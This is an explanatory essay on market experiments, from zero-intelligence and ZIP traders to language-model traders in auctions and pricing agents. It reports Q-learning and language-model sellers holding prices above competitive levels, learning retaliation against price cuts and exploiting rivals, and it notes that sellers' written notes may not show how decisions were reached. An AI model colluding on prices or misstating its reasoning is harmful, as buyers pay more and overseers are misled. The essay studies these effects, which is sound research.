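Gjerstad and Shachat add that the efficiency result was not entirely new. In 1975 Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter proved that if traders never propose trades that would leave themselves worse off, random proposals eventually lead to an allocation that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. Their proof covers a broad class of simple trading processes, including a form of the double auction.

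The objection is right about real exchanges. It is weaker for the laboratory, where Smith's instructions forbade sellers to go below their limits, which made the ban one of the rules. Part of Gode and Sunder's claim holds even on a real exchange. Traders whose only skill is refusing losses can still realise nearly all the gains in this kind of auction, and refusing losses is a modest requirement.

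Zero-intelligence traders also need enough attempts to trade. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* shows that without fresh draws, individual rationality is no longer enough to make a market efficient. The continuous double auction still did better than other sequential protocols, which supports Gode and Sunder's emphasis on rules. But learning raised efficiency sharply, whereas it had lowered it slightly with fresh draws. Traders' intelligence therefore matters much more when they have few attempts. In *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, Li Calzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011) found that traders need not redraw at every opportunity, but that the designer has to tune the redraw rate carefully.

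### Prices need some learning

Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices in their constrained markets came close to equilibrium, but this claim has held up less well. Gjerstad and Shachat simulated 150 periods with constrained random traders and compared the spread of prices with that in human markets. The median standard deviation was 8.53 for the programs and 1.70 for people. They compare the random market to a grain exchange where the first wheat contract of the day sells for $624, the next for $371 and the third for $736, until the last happens to sell for about the equilibrium price of $514. The range of prices does narrow during a period, as the buyers willing to pay the most and the sellers willing to accept the least leave. But they all return for the next period, and the range widens again because the random traders don't learn.

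Even the average price can miss the equilibrium by a wide and predictable margin when supply and demand are not symmetric, as Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* (1997). *Time Matters* (2021) gives the example of a horizontal supply curve, where every seller has the same cost. If there are more sellers than buyers, competition should push the price down to that cost. But a random seller always asks for at least its cost and usually for more, so nearly every trade takes place above the equilibrium price. The problem does not appear in Smith's first market because supply and demand there are symmetric.

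Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a trader with a little learning, which they called zero-intelligence-plus, or ZIP. It keeps a profit margin and adjusts it to what it observes. Imagine a ZIP seller who asks $2.10:

- If a rival asks $2.30 and finds a buyer, the seller raises its margin.
- If a rival asks $1.90 and nobody accepts, the seller lowers its margin.
- If another seller accepts a bid of $1.80, which this one would have refused, it also lowers its margin.

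Each adjustment covers only part of the distance to a target price. With a target of $2.30 and a step of 0.3, an ask of $2.10 moves to $2.16. The full rule also carries over some momentum from earlier adjustments. According to *Time Matters*, markets of ZIP traders behaved like markets of human traders in all of Smith's original set-ups, symmetric or not.

ZIP traders also divide the gains from trade more like people do. At the equilibrium price, Smith's $3.25 buyer earns $1.25. If she pays $2.90, she earns 35 cents, and the other 90 cents goes to a seller without affecting efficiency. Profit dispersion measures such departures as the root mean square of the differences between each trader's actual profit and equilibrium profit. Gode and Sunder recorded that their constrained random traders did worse than humans on this measure, as *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021)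 notes. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), Gode and Sunder also proposed profit dispersion as a better test of traders' intelligence. In some of Cliff and Bruten's markets, profit dispersion among ZIP traders was about a tenth of that among constrained random traders.

### Traders who wait for others

If a market's efficiency came almost entirely from its rules, traders more skilled than ZIP should not reduce it. A tournament at the Santa Fe Institute in 1990 gave reason to doubt this. Researchers and companies entered 30 programs in a double auction that paid prize money in proportion to their profits. The winner, written by Todd Kaplan, stayed out of the bidding until the best bid and best ask were close together, then took the deal. The runner-up used a similar strategy.

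Efficiency in the tournament was somewhat lower than in human markets, though it reached about 97% in further runs without the worst entrants. The organisers then let profitable programs multiply at the expense of the others. Kaplan's program spread, and as it became the majority, overall efficiency fell because the program relied on other traders to haggle. The rules were the same throughout, so the loss came from the change in the mix of traders, even though the program that spread had done very well individually.

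### People against programs

In most of these experiments, the traders were either all human or all software. Das, Hanson, Kephart and colleagues at IBM (2001) mixed the two in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*. Their sessions had six people and six programs, each with a fixed role as buyer or seller. Some programs used an improved version of ZIP. Others used Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut's strategy, which estimates from recent trading how likely the other side is to accept each price, then picks the price with the highest expected profit. It would choose a price with a 90% chance of earning 25 cents, worth 22.5 cents on average, over one with a 50% chance of earning 40 cents, worth 20.

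The programs did better than the humans in every experiment. According to Niu and Parsons, they earned about 20% more profit. The humans made mistakes, although they improved as they got used to the trading software. The market as a whole was about as efficient as in earlier studies, so the programs' advantage came mostly from taking a larger share of the gains.

Das and colleagues also found that trading in the mixed markets stayed far from equilibrium, which had not happened in markets of only people or only programs. Grossklags and Schmidt (2006) instead say that the mixed markets in these experiments generally converged and were more efficient than human ones. The original team's account deserves more weight on prices, but Grossklags and Schmidt rightly point out that each condition rested on a single observation.

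Their own experiment had 108 human participants in 18 sessions, six for each condition. Participants traded five contracts whose combined value was always 100. The program was an arbitrageur. When all five contracts were on offer for a total of less than 100, it bought the set and sold it to the bank for a sure profit, and it did the reverse when traders bid a total of more than 100 for them. The market was less efficient when participants did not know about the program than when there was no program at all, although one would expect arbitrage to correct prices. Telling participants about the program brought prices closer to the contracts' true values. The program and the trading rules were the same whether or not participants were told, so the difference came from what they believed about the other traders.

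Later work repeated IBM's finding that software can beat people. In *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, De Luca and Cliff ran a similar contest in which traders could act at any moment, and a strategy called adaptive-aggressive performed best. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* disputes that ranking. The best strategy depends on which other strategies are in the market, as Kaplan's program had already shown.

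Language models do not automatically have the advantage of other software. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) entered nine of them, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in a negotiation tournament against conventional programs. The models lost significantly to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. They are small by current standards, and the tournament was not a double auction, so the result is weak evidence of how the largest models would trade.

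### Language models in Smith's market

Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, rebuilt Smith's first market with 22 separate sessions of ChatGPT-4. Their program picked a session at random and gave it the chance to post a price. When activity stopped, the program sent up to three final calls before closing the round. At the start of the next round, each session received a summary of earlier trades.

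| Round | People: trades | People: average price | GPT-4: trades | GPT-4: average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 6 | $2.04 |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 5 | $2.20 |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 6 | $2.11 |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 6 | $2.12 |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 6 | $2.02 |

The average price for people moved towards $2.00 and stayed there, while GPT-4's started close to $2.00, moved away and came back. Jia and Yuan conclude that the model could not adapt from one round to the next, but a single series of five rounds is weak evidence for that.

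Jia and Yuan's coefficients of convergence can't show that GPT-4 matched people, because they don't measure the same thing as Smith's. They run from 4.17 in the first round through 20.00 in the second to 2.67 in the last, which is below Smith's final 3.5. In every round, the figure is, to within a cent, the distance in cents between the average price and $2.00, whereas Smith's coefficient measures how far individual prices stray. A round with three trades at $1.00 and three at $3.00 would score zero on Jia and Yuan's measure and 50 on Smith's. Jia and Yuan did not report efficiency.

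*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* reports both measures for three populations of newer models in the same market, labelled GPT Small, GPT Large and Gemini Large. None was fully efficient in any round. GPT Small did best. Its efficiency rose from 79% in the first round to 91% in the fifth, while its coefficient of convergence fell from 27.6 to 11.7, about the same as the 11.8 that Smith's students had in their first round.

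GPT Large averaged only 3.8 trades in its second round and realised 59% of the possible gains. The small number of trades explains only part of the shortfall. In Smith's market, the three best trades are worth $6.00 and the four best $7.00, so an average of 3.8 well-chosen trades could have realised about 91%. Some of the traders with the most to gain must therefore have been left out. The same problem appeared in GPT Small's first round, which averaged 5.5 trades, nearly the full number, but realised only 79% of the possible gains.

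The way the models bid probably explains this result. They tended to improve on the best standing quote by a single cent, and the program capped trading at 300 turns. If the best bid is $1.00 and the best ask is $3.00, closing the gap one cent at a time takes 200 turns. Small steps also keep the auction from sorting traders by their price limits. If a buyer willing to pay $3.25 and one willing to pay $1.75 each add one cent to the last bid, their bids look the same until the price passes $1.75. Random traders avoid this problem by chance, because the buyer with the higher limit often bids more than $1.75.

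It remains unclear how much of the loss comes from the models rather than the cap on turns. Jia and Yuan used final calls instead of a cap, and the much older GPT-4 completed five or six trades in every round. The newer models may concede less when bargaining, or they may only have run out of turns.

### When traders see each other's limits

Traders in a sealed auction cannot haggle or try again with a different price. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, ran one with three buyers and three sellers in 30 markets, using ten language models. Every trader submitted one price. The program ranked the bids from high to low and the asks from low to high, then paired them in that order. If a pair's bid was at least as high as its ask, the trade went through at the midpoint.

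The rules for matching stayed the same, but the information changed. In one condition, traders knew their own limit and how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact values and costs. These are the efficiencies, in per cent, for five of the models:

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
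| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

More information made these markets less efficient because the traders used it to bargain harder. Suppose a buyer values the good at 100 and the seller's cost is 30. A buyer who knows the cost may offer 40, and a seller who knows the value may ask for 90. They then fail to trade and lose a combined gain of 70, although any price between 30 and 100 would have benefited both.

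With exact information, sellers run by all ten models asked for more above their costs, and buyers run by nine of the models offered less relative to their values. The ranking of bids and asks still paired the right buyers and sellers, but gains were lost because some profitable pairs did not trade. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs could have realised over 99% of the possible gains if all the profitable ones had traded.

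The rules of a market include who sees what, so this is partly evidence that rules matter. A designer could restore most of the lost efficiency by withholding the exact numbers. But showing them lowered efficiency by about 35 percentage points with Grok 4.7 and by less than two with Claude Sonnet 5, so the effect of a rule also depends on the traders. The loss occurred even when two models were mixed. Erdogan and colleagues tried all six pairings of four models, and every pairing did worse with exact information, by between 4.9 and 14.6 points.

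### Random traders and language models together

The 99% efficiency of Gode and Sunder's random traders can't be compared fairly with the 91% of GPT Small, because the two experiments had different limits and different ways of ending a period. A fair comparison would test both kinds of trader under the same rules.

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) comes closest. In its simulation, ten households sell spare solar power and ten buy it, through one sealed double auction a day for 100 days. Households can also buy power from the grid at 20 cents a unit or sell it to the grid at 10. Random bidders draw a price between those two, so they can never do worse than trading with the grid, like constrained zero-intelligence traders. Learning agents mostly repeat the price that has earned them the most so far and sometimes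 try another at random. The language-model agents, which run on GPT-5-mini, receive both grid prices and the results of their last ten rounds.

Lotfi and colleagues first gave each kind of trader its own market. Each unit of power that households trade among themselves saves them 10 cents in total, whoever trades it, so the amount traded measures efficiency directly. For about 40 days, the language models traded much more power than the others. The learning agents then caught up, but the random bidders never did, as one would expect from the work on fresh draws, since they got only one attempt a day.

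The researchers then put all three kinds of trader into one market in equal numbers. The language models and learning agents did about equally well until both grid prices rose by 7 cents. The learning agents kept choosing prices that had worked before and ended up behind even the random bidders, whose range had moved with the grid prices. The language models read the new prices in their prompts and performed much as before. This shows which traders cope best with a change, but not how efficient a continuous market like Smith's would be with the same mix of traders.

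In the market with only language models, the price rose from about 14 cents to about 18 over the 100 days, while the amount traded stayed high. Lotfi and colleagues compare this price with a Nash equilibrium price of 15 cents. But supply and demand balance at any price between 10 and 20 cents, because all ten sellers would accept anything above 10 and all ten buyers would pay anything below 20. The rise moved money from buyers to sellers without reducing efficiency, and it does not prove collusion.

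*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also mixes language models with random traders, in a market for a single asset. The price followed the asset's underlying value more closely as the share of language models grew. This result concerns the accuracy of prices, and a market can be nearly 100% efficient even when its prices fluctuate widely, as the random traders of 1993 showed.

An easy, direct test would be to put constrained random traders into the market of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, with the same cards and the same cap of 300 turns. If the random traders realised 95% or more of the gains, the likely cause of the language models' shortfall would be their one-cent bidding. If the random traders also fell short, the likely cause would be the cap.

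## Why automated sellers fall into price wars

Unlike traders in a double auction, most online shops post a price, and buyers take it or go elsewhere. IBM's Information Economies project simulated shops of this kind, with a program setting each seller's price. Prices often fell for a long time, jumped back up and began to fall again.

A price war here means a cycle in which sellers keep slightly undercutting one another until the price is so low that one of them does better by raising it sharply. The others follow, and the undercutting resumes. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (2021) points out that Edgeworth's own theory predicted constantly changing prices more than a regular cycle. The regular version comes from Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who modelled two far-sighted firms that take turns changing their prices.

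*The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019) contains a version small enough to work through by hand. Two shops can charge 1, 1.45 or 2.1. The cheaper shop gets three quarters of the customers, and equal prices split them evenly. If half the customers count as 1, a shop earns the following:

| Rival's price | Charging 2.1 | Charging 1.45 | Charging 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.10 | **2.18** | 1.50 |
| 1.45 | 1.05 | 1.45 | **1.50** |
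| 1 | **1.05** | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The best reply to a price of 2.1 is 1.45, the best reply to 1.45 is 1, and the best reply to 1 is 2.1, so the shops keep cycling through these three prices. The cycle continues even if the shops sometimes make mistakes, and it speeds up as they pick the best reply more reliably.

In ordinary competition, undercutting also drives the price down, but the price then stays near cost because no seller gains by raising it. Punishment can also look like a price war for a while, but a seller who punishes gives up profit now to make another seller's undercutting unprofitable. When the two shops cut prices, each cut is the most profitable reply at that moment.

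### Five sellers and a shopbot

Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic Pricing by Software Agents*, studied five sellers of an identical product that costs nothing to produce. Each buyer wants one unit, and buyers' maximum prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 70% of them would buy at a price of 0.3. A quarter of the buyers check one seller at random, a quarter compare two, and half use a shopbot to compare all five.

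The share of buyers a seller serves depends only on its rank:

| Seller | Buyers who check one | Buyers who compare two | Buyers who compare all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 5% | 10% | 50% | 65% |
| Second | 5% | 7.5% | 0 | 12.5% |
| Third | 5% | 5% | 0 | 10% |
| Fourth | 5% | 2.5% | 0 | 7.5% |
| Most expensive | 5% | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The middle column comes from counting pairs of sellers. Five sellers form ten pairs. The cheapest seller is in four of them and wins all four, so it gets four tenths of the 25%.

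Suppose all five charge about 0.40. A seller that undercuts the rest earns 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.156. Its alternative is to give up on the buyers who compare and charge the others as much as is profitable. That price is 0.5, where $p(1-p)$ is largest, and it earns 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. Undercutting is far better, and it remains better until the two are equal:

$$0.65\,p(1-p) = 0.05 \times 0.25, \qquad p \approx 0.0196$$

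By then the price is almost down to the sellers' cost of zero. One seller jumps to 0.5 and earns 0.0125. The next prices just below 0.5, which is the fourth-lowest price, and earns 0.075 × 0.25, or about 0.019. The third seller to jump earns 0.025 and the fourth earns 0.031. The last prices just below all of them and earns about 0.16. Each seller earns more by jumping than the one before, so they are all soon back near 0.5.

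The cycle occurs only when some buyers use the shopbot and others check only one shop. If everyone used the shopbot, the most expensive seller would sell nothing, so no seller would gain by raising its price sharply, and the price would stay at the bottom. If everyone checked only one shop, undercutting would win no customers, and all five sellers would charge 0.5.

### Three pricing algorithms

The sellers in this cycle use short-sighted best response. Each uses the demand and its rivals' prices to calculate which price would earn it the most if no other seller reacted. The IBM researchers compared this method with two other algorithms.

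A game-theoretic seller draws its price at random from a Nash equilibrium distribution, because a rival would undercut any predictable price. In this market the prices range from 0.0196, where the seller is almost certainly the cheapest, to 0.5, where it is almost certainly the most expensive. Every price in the range has the same expected profit, 0.0125. Any seller can earn that much from the buyers who check only one seller, so prices can't fall to cost here. *Spiders and Crawlers and Bots, Oh My*, a law paper on shopbots, is therefore wrong about this kind of market when it says that ideal game-theoretic pricing would push prices down to cost.

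A derivative-following seller has no information about buyers or rivals. It keeps moving its price in the same direction while its profit rises, and reverses direction when profit falls. Groups of these sellers drift towards high prices. If a seller cuts its price from 0.30 to 0.28 while its nearest rival charges 0.25, it is still more expensive than the rival, so it serves the same share of buyers at a lower margin. Its profit falls, and it raises its price again. A small increase usually leaves its price rank unchanged too, but adds to its profit, so the seller keeps raising its price.

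The demand shares are enough to work out what most of these groups earn. For the price war, the figure assumes that the price falls in equal small steps.

| Five sellers | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| A cartel | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Short-sighted best response | slides from 0.5 to 0.02, then resets | about 0.035 |
| Game-theoretic | random, from 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.0125 |
| Four derivative followers at 0.5, one best-response seller just below | about 0.5 | 0.16 for the best-response seller, 0.02 for the others |

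In the price war, the sellers earn about 30% less than a cartel would, but nearly three times as much as the game-theoretic sellers. The last row shows why they end up in a price war. Derivative followers near 0.5 do almost as well as a cartel, but a seller among them that switches to best response roughly triples its profit until the others switch too. When all five have switched, each earns 0.035, less than the cartel's 0.05. The incentives are the same as in the two-seller pricing table, except that the sellers are choosing an algorithm instead of a price.

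Buyers benefit from the price cycle. The total gap between what buyers would pay and what they do pay averages about 0.28 over the cycle, compared with 0.125 if the price stayed at 0.5. The bigger concern in *Spiders and Crawlers and Bots, Oh My* is side effects. A seller gains by resetting its price sooner than its rivals, so each has a reason to check the others' prices as often as possible. The paper predicts that the resulting flood of queries will either overload websites or lead shopbots and sellers to charge each other for price information, which would bring back the search costs that shopbots had removed.

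### Looking ahead

A best-response seller cuts its price without considering that its rival will cut next. In *Foresight-Based Pricing Algorithms in Agent Economies*, Tesauro and Kephart (2000) had sellers take the rival's response into account.

A market with two sellers who take turns shows what this changes. Suppose that half the buyers check one seller at random and half check both, so the cheaper seller serves 75% and the other 25%. The price has slid to 0.12. A short-sighted seller compares 0.75 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.079 from undercutting with 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 from jumping to 0.5, and undercuts. A seller that looks one reply ahead adds up its profit before and after the rival moves:

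- If it undercuts, it earns 0.079 now. The rival then undercuts it, and it earns 0.026, for a total of about 0.106.
- If it jumps to 0.5, it earns 0.0625 now. The rival follows to just below 0.5, and it earns 0.0625 again, for a total of 0.125.

The seller therefore raises its price. Short-sighted sellers let the price fall to about 0.09 before one of them resets it, whereas sellers that look one step ahead reset it at about 0.15. This foresight raises the average price over the cycle from about 0.30 to about 0.32 and the sellers' combined profit by about 7%, but it doesn't end the price war. In Tesauro and Kephart's simulated economies, which also had two sellers, foresight raised profits and either damped the price wars or eliminated them.

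A practical weakness of their method was that a seller had to predict its rival's reply. *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Tesauro and Kephart, 2002) let sellers learn this from experience. In the Q-learning formula, the situation that follows a seller's price already includes the rival's reply. With a discount factor of zero, a Q-learning seller considers only immediate profit, as the best-response program does. A higher discount factor makes an undercut less attractive if it provokes another undercut.

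Two sellers learning at once were not guaranteed to settle on stable policies, because each one's best policy kept changing as the other learned. They still did so in all three economies that Tesauro and Kephart tried when the discount factor was small, and in some cases when it was large. The sellers earned more than they did with short-sighted pricing or a short look-ahead, and price wars shrank or disappeared. In the shopbot economy, two identical sellers sometimes ended up with different policies, depending on the discount factor and the starting conditions.

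The researchers presented this as a cure for a malfunction. It helped the sellers, but buyers paid more. Production in the shopbot market costs nothing, so as long as prices stay at or below 0.5, the sellers can increase their combined profit from the same buyers only by charging them more. Some buyers also drop out as prices rise, and at a steady 0.5 half of them buy nothing. Since 2020, economists have studied high prices among Q-learning sellers mainly as possible collusion.

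A price cycle may be a sign of collusion, according to *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025). It argues that designers who each tuned a Q-learning program for their own profit would choose settings unlikely to produce cycles. If prices cycle at a high average level, the designers may have coordinated on the settings. The argument extrapolates from a study of road traffic, and it could apply only to Q-learning, since best-response sellers produce cycles without any coordination between their designers.

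### Undercutting among language models

Most simulated shops used to test language models can't show a price war. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts one merchant in charge of up to four online stores for a year, but its customers follow a fixed demand formula and no rival language model competes for them. According to the paper's comparison of similar tests, both versions of Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine, also involve a single business.

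*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) has 20 language-model retailers compete. Each buyer considers only some of the shops, chosen partly by their slogans, and buys from the cheapest one with stock. This resembles the shopbot market, with its partly informed buyers. But the simulation lasts six steps, too short to tell a repeating cycle from an initial adjustment, and the largest changes came between the first and second steps.

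The closest match to the old cycle comes from Bichler and colleagues. Their sellers offered an identical product with a cost of 0.10 and a price ceiling of 0.36, and the cheapest seller served the whole market of 1,000 units. In a run with three sellers using Gemini 3 Flash, the market price repeatedly fell towards cost and jumped back up, mostly between 0.11 and 0.35. It averaged 0.26 over the last 100 of 300 periods. Two sellers using GPT-5.6 Terra with moderate reasoning also alternated between restoring a high price and undercutting it.

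The price path looks like the one from 2000, but the old mechanism can't explain the resets. In the shopbot market, a seller jumps to a high price because it immediately earns more from the 5% of buyers who check only its price. Here the most expensive seller sells nothing, so a short-sighted seller would follow the price down and never jump back up.

The jump costs a seller little. At a price of 0.11, the whole market is worth 10 per period, and a seller that matches its two rivals earns about 3.3. At the ceiling, the market is worth 260, or about 87 each. Giving up a few units of profit makes sense if the others are likely to follow. A seller that reasons this way is closer to Maskin and Tirole's far-sighted firms than to IBM's best-response programs. The sellers' notes fit this reading. In 94% of cases, notes from sellers of this type discussed rivals, for example how to avoid price wars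 or reset after a period of low prices. But Bichler and colleagues warn that such notes may not show how the model reached its decision. The prompt also told the sellers to explore many pricing strategies, so some of the jumps may have been experiments.

It is also unclear how common these cycles are, because each result comes from a single run. With four Gemini sellers instead of three, early attempts to raise the price failed, but from period 74 all four charged the ceiling price and split the profit equally. That could be an effect of the fourth seller or chance.

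Prices also seem to depend on what the sellers can see. Bichler and colleagues paired one Gemini seller that saw past prices with another that worked from a summary of past results. When the second seller could also see its rival's prices, both kept their prices near the ceiling, and the second undercut the first by one small step about a third of the time. When the second seller couldn't see those prices, prices cycled and averaged 0.26. The second seller still took 71% of the profit, mostly by staying below a rival that kept returning to high prices. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest".

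There was no price war among other sellers, which saw only a summary of their own results and revised their prices every 25 or 50 periods. In ten runs of each version, the price fell to about 0.113 and stayed there, as in ordinary competition. The evidence for this result is stronger than the evidence for the cycles.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran 20 markets for each combination of four cheap language models, with four sellers in every market. The products differed slightly, so a more expensive seller kept some customers. If all four sellers charged the monopoly price of 2.05, each earned 0.20, but one that cut its price to 1.50 would earn 0.34. Even so, undercutting seldom set off a price war. Gemini tended to hold the highest price, and its rivals settled a few cents below. Once the market was stable, Gemini cut its price in response to a new undercut only about one time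 in five, whereas a best-response seller would have done so whenever it was profitable. Markets with at least two sellers running GPT-5-nano didn't settle, but when all four ran on it, prices drifted above the monopoly level.

Concern about a price war may keep prices up. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes a test in which Fish and colleagues returned finished simulations to an earlier point, replaced a seller's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and ran the simulations again from there. The seller charged significantly more than it had the first time. IBM's best-response programs did not take the risk of a price war into account, because they set prices as if rivals would not react.

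The wording of a prompt can also push prices down. Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and two of the original prompts. With the prompt that stressed protecting profitability, 76% of runs ended above the Nash price. With the prompt that mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, only 29% did, and the average price was below Nash. These figures are averages over the last 50 periods, so they don't show whether the lower prices were moving in cycles.

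## What makes high prices collusion

Two sellers who both charge a high price may be colluding, or they may not have found out that a lower price would earn them more. Buyers pay the same either way. The difference is what would happen if one seller cut its price.

Suppose the two sellers in the pricing table have both charged the high price for a long time and earn 10 each. A may be keeping its price high because B would respond to an undercut by lowering its own prices. Or B might not react at all, and A could earn 15 by undercutting but has never tried it. Economists call only the first case collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, in which collusion involves "a reward-punishment scheme" that gives firms a reason to keep prices above the competitive level.

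By this definition, prices are collusive only if they are above the Nash level and an undercut sets off a punishment that costs the cheater more than it gained from undercutting. Economists call high prices without such a punishment "spurious" collusion, because they last only while the sellers overlook a profitable price cut.

Not everyone uses the word this way. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) identifies at least three phenomena that researchers have called algorithmic collusion. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because collusion in competition law generally requires an agreement between firms.

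### How much the future has to count

A punishment deters cheating only if the seller cares enough about later profits. Suppose B follows a grim trigger strategy, pricing high until A undercuts it and then pricing low forever. A earns 10 in every round if it never undercuts B. If it undercuts B now, it earns 15 in this round and 6 in every later round, because pricing low is then the best it can do.

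Let $\delta$ be the weight that A puts on profit in the next round, with $\delta^2$ on the round after that, and so on. A has no reason to cheat if

$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 15 + \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $10 \ge 15 - 9\delta$, and therefore

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{15-10}{15-6} = \frac{5}{9} \approx 0.56$$

The numerator is the gain from cheating for one round. The denominator is the gap between the profit from cheating and the profit under punishment. With a weight of 0.5, cheating is worth 21 in total and staying honest 20, so A cheats. With a weight of 0.6, cheating is worth 24 and staying honest 25, so A stays honest.

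B's threat is also credible, because once A prices low, B earns 6 by pricing low too and only 2 by pricing high.

A punishment can be shorter than this, but a single round in which both price low is too short, because it costs A at most 4 and A gained 5 by undercutting. Two rounds are enough if $4\delta + 4\delta^2 \ge 5$, which requires a weight of at least about 0.72. B could also use tit-for-tat, charging whatever A charged in the previous round. If A undercuts once and then returns to the high price, it earns 15 and then 2, because B prices low in the second round. A earns 8 less in that round than if it had kept its price high throughout, so tit-for-tat deters cheating if the weight is at least 5/8, or 0.625.

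### Sellers that learned to retaliate

Most simulations before 2020 reported the prices that learning sellers reached and said little about the strategies behind them. Calvano and colleagues looked at both. They paired two Q-learning sellers with slightly different products, each costing 1 to make. Seller $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

where the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy neither product. The formula gives these profits per period:

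| Prices | Profit |
|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price, 1.47 | 0.223 each |
| Both at the monopoly price, 1.925 | 0.337 each |
| One undercuts to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.925 | 0.412 for the one that undercuts |

A grim trigger then deters deviation if the discount factor is at least $(0.412-0.337)/(0.412-0.223)$, or about 0.40. The sellers' discount factor was 0.95, so they were easily patient enough to collude.

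Each seller could choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Its state was the pair of prices from the previous period, which gives 225 states and a table of 3,375 cells. In the main experiment the learning rate was 0.15, and random exploration alone updated each cell about 20 times. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and measured the outcome with a profit index:

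$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller at the end, $\pi^N$ is the profit at the Nash price and $\pi^M$ is the profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It averaged 0.85, which means a profit of about 0.32 per seller per period. The index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the amount of exploration.

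They then tested whether one seller would punish the other for cutting its price. They let a pair settle, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller followed its learned strategy throughout, and the seller that had cut its price went back to its own strategy in the next period.

When two agents had settled at a price of 1.78 and one cut its price, the other lowered its own by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54, however large the cut had been. The agent that had cut first also priced low, a little above its rival. Prices then climbed back, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods.

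The demand formula shows why this hurts the cheater. At a price of 1.78, each seller earns 0.323 per period. Cutting to 1.62 raises the cheater's profit to 0.355 for one period, a gain of about 0.03. In the next period, with both prices near 1.54, the cheater earns about 0.25, which is 0.07 less than it earned at 1.78, so it loses more than twice what it gained from the cut in the first period of the price war alone. Counting all later periods, cheating lowered discounted profits by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

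No pair learned a grim trigger, a strategy that responds to a single price cut with low prices forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that sellers who experiment at random would sooner or later set it off by accident. The strategies that lasted could recover from such experiments.

### High prices from poor learning

Sellers can also reach high prices without any means of punishing each other. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated firms that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The firms generally learned to hold back output, which raises the price. Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion and presented Q-learning as one of the few learning models that produce it without a punishment mechanism. But Calvano and colleagues point out that firms with no memory and no concern for the future held back even more output. Such firms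 cannot respond to a rival's past behaviour, and the threat of future punishment would not deter them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) deliberately simulated two sellers without memory or foresight. The sellers offered an identical product that cost them 2 and could charge up to 10 for it. The seller with the lower price made the whole sale. Competition should have pushed the price down to 2.03 or 2.13, the two Nash equilibrium prices among those the sellers could choose. Across 100 runs, the median price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06.

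This happened because each seller revised its estimate only for the price it had just charged. Suppose both sellers charge 8. They split the sale and earn 3 each, and either could earn 5.90 by cutting its price to 7.90. But each may have charged 7.90 several times when its rival was cheaper, sold nothing, and lowered its estimate for that price. If a seller's estimates for all other prices are now below 3, it stays at 8 and never tries 7.90 again, even though that price would now earn more.

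Asker and colleagues then had the sellers calculate, after every period, what each of the other prices would have earned. All 100 runs now settled at 2.13 after about 105 periods. Sellers programmed only to assume that higher prices do not increase sales also came much closer to this result than the original sellers did. Their median price was 2.13 and their highest was 3.84.

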